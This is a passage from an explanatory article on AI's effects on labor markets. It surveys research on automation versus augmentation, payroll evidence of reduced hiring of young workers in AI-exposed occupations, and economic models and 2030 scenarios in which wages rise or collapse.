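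In his essay, Brynjolfsson gives reason to worry about wages if developers concentrate on imitating humans, but he does not forecast that wages will collapse. He expects AI to create record wealth, says that both automation and augmentation can bring enormous benefits, and does not want to slow the technology down. He wants governments to tax labor and capital more equally and support training, and he wants researchers to replace the Turing Test with goals that go beyond anything people could do alone.

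### Telling augmentation from automation

His advice is useful only if people can tell the two apart. Brynjolfsson admits that this is harder in practice than in theory, that most technologies do some of each, and that officials probably can't sort them in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a finer classification in their February 2026 paper on "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable.

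| What the technology does | Example | Is it good for workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Depends on how far prices fall |
| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Depends on how far prices fall |
| Takes over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | It makes existing expertise less valuable, though it may lower prices |
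| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter | Newcomers gain, but experts may lose |
| Creates tasks that need new expertise | Fiber-optic networks | Yes |

Only technologies that create new tasks count as clearly pro-worker. By this standard, Autor's 2024 proposal has mixed effects, because helping nurses do doctors' work makes doctors less scarce. Ride-hailing apps similarly opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car and a phone, and drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

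The same software can also help or harm workers depending on how an employer uses it. One AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest suggests products and techniques, then uses a camera to check the finished work. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools differ little technically. They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

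A Chinese delivery platform provides a clearer example of AI supporting workers. It added a tool that converts between speech and text so that couriers with impaired hearing could talk to customers by phone. These couriers had been getting more bad reviews than others, but with the tool they closed that gap and began to outperform the other couriers. The tool removed an obstacle and left the couriers' main work to them.

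Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market produces too little pro-worker AI. Managers may automate well-paid jobs to keep more of the profit for shareholders, even if total output falls. Developers already know how to sell software that cuts costs, and many want to build machines that outperform people at everything. These motives are plausible, but the three economists acknowledge that their evidence for a shortage of pro-worker AI is anecdotal.

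They suggest nine policies. Several of these, including equal taxes on labor and equipment, stronger competition policy and a greater say for workers, would not require officials to classify technologies. Government could also use its power as a buyer, since it pays for a large part of US health care and education. Federal incentives helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that governments can speed up adoption, but not that they can ensure that a technology helps its users.

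The proposal to give workers legal rights over the expertise that AI learns from them would help keep that expertise scarce, while the proposal to loosen licensing rules would make expertise less scarce by letting nurses and paralegals do more of what doctors and lawyers do. Each could help some workers, but a government that adopted both would still have to decide whose pay to protect.

### What data on workers show

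In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for early effects of AI in records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could speed up.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI and 6% in the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers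 had no comparable gap.

Firms made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little with exposure, for young workers overall and for new hires. The pay figures exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares, and wages often respond slowly. Payroll records for a job also leave out people who were not hired for it and may now earn less elsewhere.

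This differs from Autor and Thompson's prediction that junior programmers' pay would fall and their number might grow. After ChatGPT appeared, young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', although the difference later shrank. The prediction may still come true if wages are slow to adjust, or if less technical newcomers find work at firms outside the sample. So far, though, the data fit a simpler explanation, which is that firms need fewer beginners.

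The results give some support to Brynjolfsson's distinction between replacing and supporting workers. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI, Claude, by whether people use it to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but not in those where it mostly helped. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used Claude to help them with tasks. However, these conversations are only a rough guide to how employers use AI.

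Economists dispute whether AI caused the fall in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points. Graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

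Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Other critics blame the rise in interest rates in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged.

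Exposed occupations also began to decline relative to other occupations before ChatGPT was released. They had boomed during the pandemic, and by late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. A return to normal could explain the decline up to that point but not the further fall of about 17 points since then.

The size of the effect across the whole economy is also uncertain. In a national census survey, young people's employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The payroll data show a gap of 13 points for the same period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration.

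Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that large language models had small effects on earnings and hours in Denmark (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). The Danish and American findings are compatible, since the earnings and hours of people with jobs can hold steady while firms hire fewer beginners.

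## The reply from economists of transformative AI

AI has so far changed hiring more than pay, and people still do most of the work in most jobs. Korinek and Restrepo can accept what Acemoglu, Autor and Brynjolfsson say about wages under those conditions, but they reply that the reasoning holds only while people keep enough work that machines cannot do. The two sides disagree about whether that limit on AI will last. Acemoglu reached his 0.66% ceiling on productivity gains by assuming that firms automate about 5% of tasks in ten years. If AI goes on to do half of all tasks, or nearly all, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move into, and wages can collapse in the same kind of model.

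### How wages can rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the task-based model to AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them and assume that machines take over the simplest tasks first. The table applies their equations to an economy with capital fixed at ten units per unit of labor and σ = 0.5. Output and the wage both start at 1.

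| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, capital is plentiful but can do few tasks, so automating another task raises output a lot. The remaining human tasks limit production and command a high price. But as machines take over more tasks, all the workers must crowd into fewer of them. When machines do 90% of tasks, each human task has five times as many workers as when machines did half. At about 91%, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

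In reality, people would invest in more machines, which would make human work scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. Faster automation can help workers up to a point, since wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9% a year, well above the 1% that represents business as usual.

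If human work has a maximum complexity, however, machines eventually do all of it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three years. Wages end about 64% below their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

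The simulations show that a wage collapse is possible, but they are weak evidence about when it would happen. The 20-year and five-year periods come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess about when such AI might arrive.

### What workers would earn after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages. In his model, AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. No employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. That cost stays above zero because computing power has other valuable uses. Wages therefore settle at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

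AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, but only because they charge less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages end up at least as high as before. Suppose a representative group of workers left to set up a zone without AI. They could produce as much there as they did before AI arrived. In a competitive economy, they cannot earn less than that by staying outside the zone, because total output would then rise if they left. The proof fails if the workers also need land, energy or other scarce resources that the AI economy also uses, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of many of these. The proof also covers only total wages, and a group's pay drops suddenly if computing power is already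 plentiful when AI learns the last task those workers had to themselves.

This result is compatible with a wage collapse. In the table above, the wage rises to a peak as automation proceeds, then falls back to its starting level when automation is complete. The workers in Restrepo's model also start with no computing power, whereas today's workers already earn more because they work alongside machines. A zone without AI would protect today's wages only if it could keep those machines.

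The labor share may also take a long time to fall to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that one human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. Eight billion brains would then have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The gap would close much sooner if AI needed far less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

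### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues ask how far these changes could go by 2030. Their model is close to Acemoglu's, with σ also at 0.5, but they add unemployment and make capital harder to expand. In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of US workers. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so an AI company has a stake in its reception, but readers can change every input to the model.

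| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
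| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Total labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share. In the extreme scenario, it is 1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99 times what it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP, which raises their income by 81%.

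Even in the extreme scenario, wages do not collapse across the board by 2030. Cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn slightly less than in mid-2026, and workers in other occupations earn much more. But nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, because the model assumes that employers are slow to cut pay. If pay adjusted freely, few cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. Cognitive occupations employ most workers, so a fall that large would be a wage collapse if it lasted. In the model it is temporary, because workers gradually change occupations until everyone earns the same wage, which is typically higher than it would have been without AI.

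### How much work AI will do, and how soon

Tawil reduces the debate about jobs to when AI will do many tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear. Wages also depend on whether tasks done by humans continue to limit output and on how fast capital can expand.

On the first question, people use AI for 4% of all work by 2030 in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. That share would need to triple by 2030 to reach the modest scenario's level, and to double about every nine and a half months to reach the extreme scenario's.

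Skeptics reply that useful technology often spreads slowly. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, points out in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (April 2026) that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. Companies had videoconferencing for years before the pandemic made them embrace it. Gimbel debated Autor and Korinek in The Wall Street Journal in June 2026, according to MIT Stone Center's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026).

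AI may spread faster, since workers can try it without waiting for their employers. Nearly one in five US companies told the Census Bureau that they had used it in the previous two weeks. But that figure doesn't distinguish companies that use AI for a few emails from those that have rebuilt their business around it.

Some experts think AI could already do far more than employers ask of it. Jason Furman once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. The estimate is one person's judgment, and many former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next.

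The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Oman Observer reports that most of the economists expected growth to rise only a little over the next 5 and 25 years. They thought rapid progress in AI was unlikely but plausible, and predicted that it would bring much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. AI specialists had broadly similar expectations, and both groups thought AI could wipe out whole categories of jobs or cause few job losses. Economists who expect rapid progress may therefore still disagree with Korinek about its consequences.

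### Whether human tasks will keep holding back output

Skeptics expect work that only people can do to become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Autor made a related point in the June debate. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* reports that he does not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how" have no economic value.

Korinek and Restrepo could agree that human judgment is essential to production and still expect wages to fall, because such judgment can pay badly if too many people offer it. Korinek and Suh show that the point at which labor stops being scarce depends only on the amounts of capital and labor, however hard it is to substitute one task for another.

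Restrepo also questions whether empathy will stay a human specialty. He doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. That is an assumption, and it seems weaker for judges or priests, whose authority may depend on being human. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after AI can do everything if society reserved enough such jobs for people.

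Physical work matters most for the scenarios to 2030. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030 and partly why wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by 34% in the extreme scenario. If robots improved quickly, construction workers and electricians could lose their advantage just as displaced office workers were trying to enter those trades.

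In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) think manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. Firms can copy software almost instantly to any available computer, but each robot has to be built, so a shortage of robots could help manual workers for a time. Kweilin Ellingrud of the McKinsey Global Institute expects large parts of the economy to need people for much longer, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The time needed to build robots is a reason to expect a delay rather than permanent protection for manual workers, because factories can keep adding robots.

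### Whether people will get the new tasks

Autor answers fears of automation by arguing that technology also creates "new expertise and new work" (quoted in MIT News). Historically, it has, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks made up for only about half of the displacement in the United States after 1987. The modest scenario assumes that this pattern continues, while the extreme scenario assumes no new human tasks.

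Korinek told Transformer that machines will learn the new jobs too, and do them more efficiently than people, leaving displaced workers with "nothing to switch to". Korinek and Suh argue that machines can do so because new jobs merely recombine basic mental operations that people already perform. Writing instructions for AI, for example, became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these steps can do the job as soon as the job appears.

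The argument is convincing if AI can do every basic operation. If it can do only most of them, a new job may still need a person for the rest, as many old jobs do. The outcome then depends mainly on how quickly AI learns compared with people. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment worries that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". Nobody can yet measure this well, because AI has displaced too few workers to show where they go or how long they keep their new jobs.

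### How fast capital can expand

Korinek and colleagues reverse the usual positions on capital by making an assumption less favorable to workers than Acemoglu's, which is that the return to capital doesn't change. In their model, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital. The average wage is more sensitive to this number than to anything else about capital's response.

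| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

The figures are for 2030 and compare each scenario with an economy without AI. When capital is scarce, even the average wage falls in the extreme scenario, and cognitive workers would do worse than the average.

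Korinek and colleagues admit that 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because AI mainly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. This reasoning is reasonable for data centers, but the extreme scenario needs 56% more capital of all kinds by 2030 than an economy without AI.

In the longer run, land and minerals could run short even if machines do not. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income to their business-as-usual simulation, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people. But they hold technology constant apart from automation. If AI made it possible to use less of the scarce resource, wages could peak later or not at all.

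### Why current data fit both the modest and the extreme scenario

Economists have found little effect from AI on the US labor market as a whole. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, saw no significant impact in July 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). Brynjolfsson said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Danish study is consistent with this, while the American payroll data show a narrower effect on young workers.

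These findings are evidence against a wage collapse that has already begun, but they are weak evidence about 2030, because all three scenarios start from the same 1.4% of work in mid-2026. With that figure, the equations of Korinek and colleagues give a rise in TFP so far of about 0.25% using the modest scenario's other inputs and 0.4% using the extreme scenario's. Either is less than five months of normal growth. Economists cannot isolate an effect that small in national statistics, especially since Federal Reserve staff attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to older causes.

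The labor share is no more informative yet. If it starts at 60%, the figure Korinek and colleagues use for the United States today, the same equations imply that AI has lowered it by 0.2 percentage points in the modest scenario and 0.8 points in the extreme one. But it was already falling before AI, by slightly more than four points in the four decades after 1980, according to research that Korinek and colleagues cite. Economists therefore could not safely attribute a fall of less than one point to AI.

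By the start of 2028, the two scenarios should be much easier to tell apart. AI would be doing about 2% of all work in the modest scenario and 7% in the extreme one. It would have lowered the labor share by less than half a percentage point in the modest scenario and by between three and four points in the extreme one.
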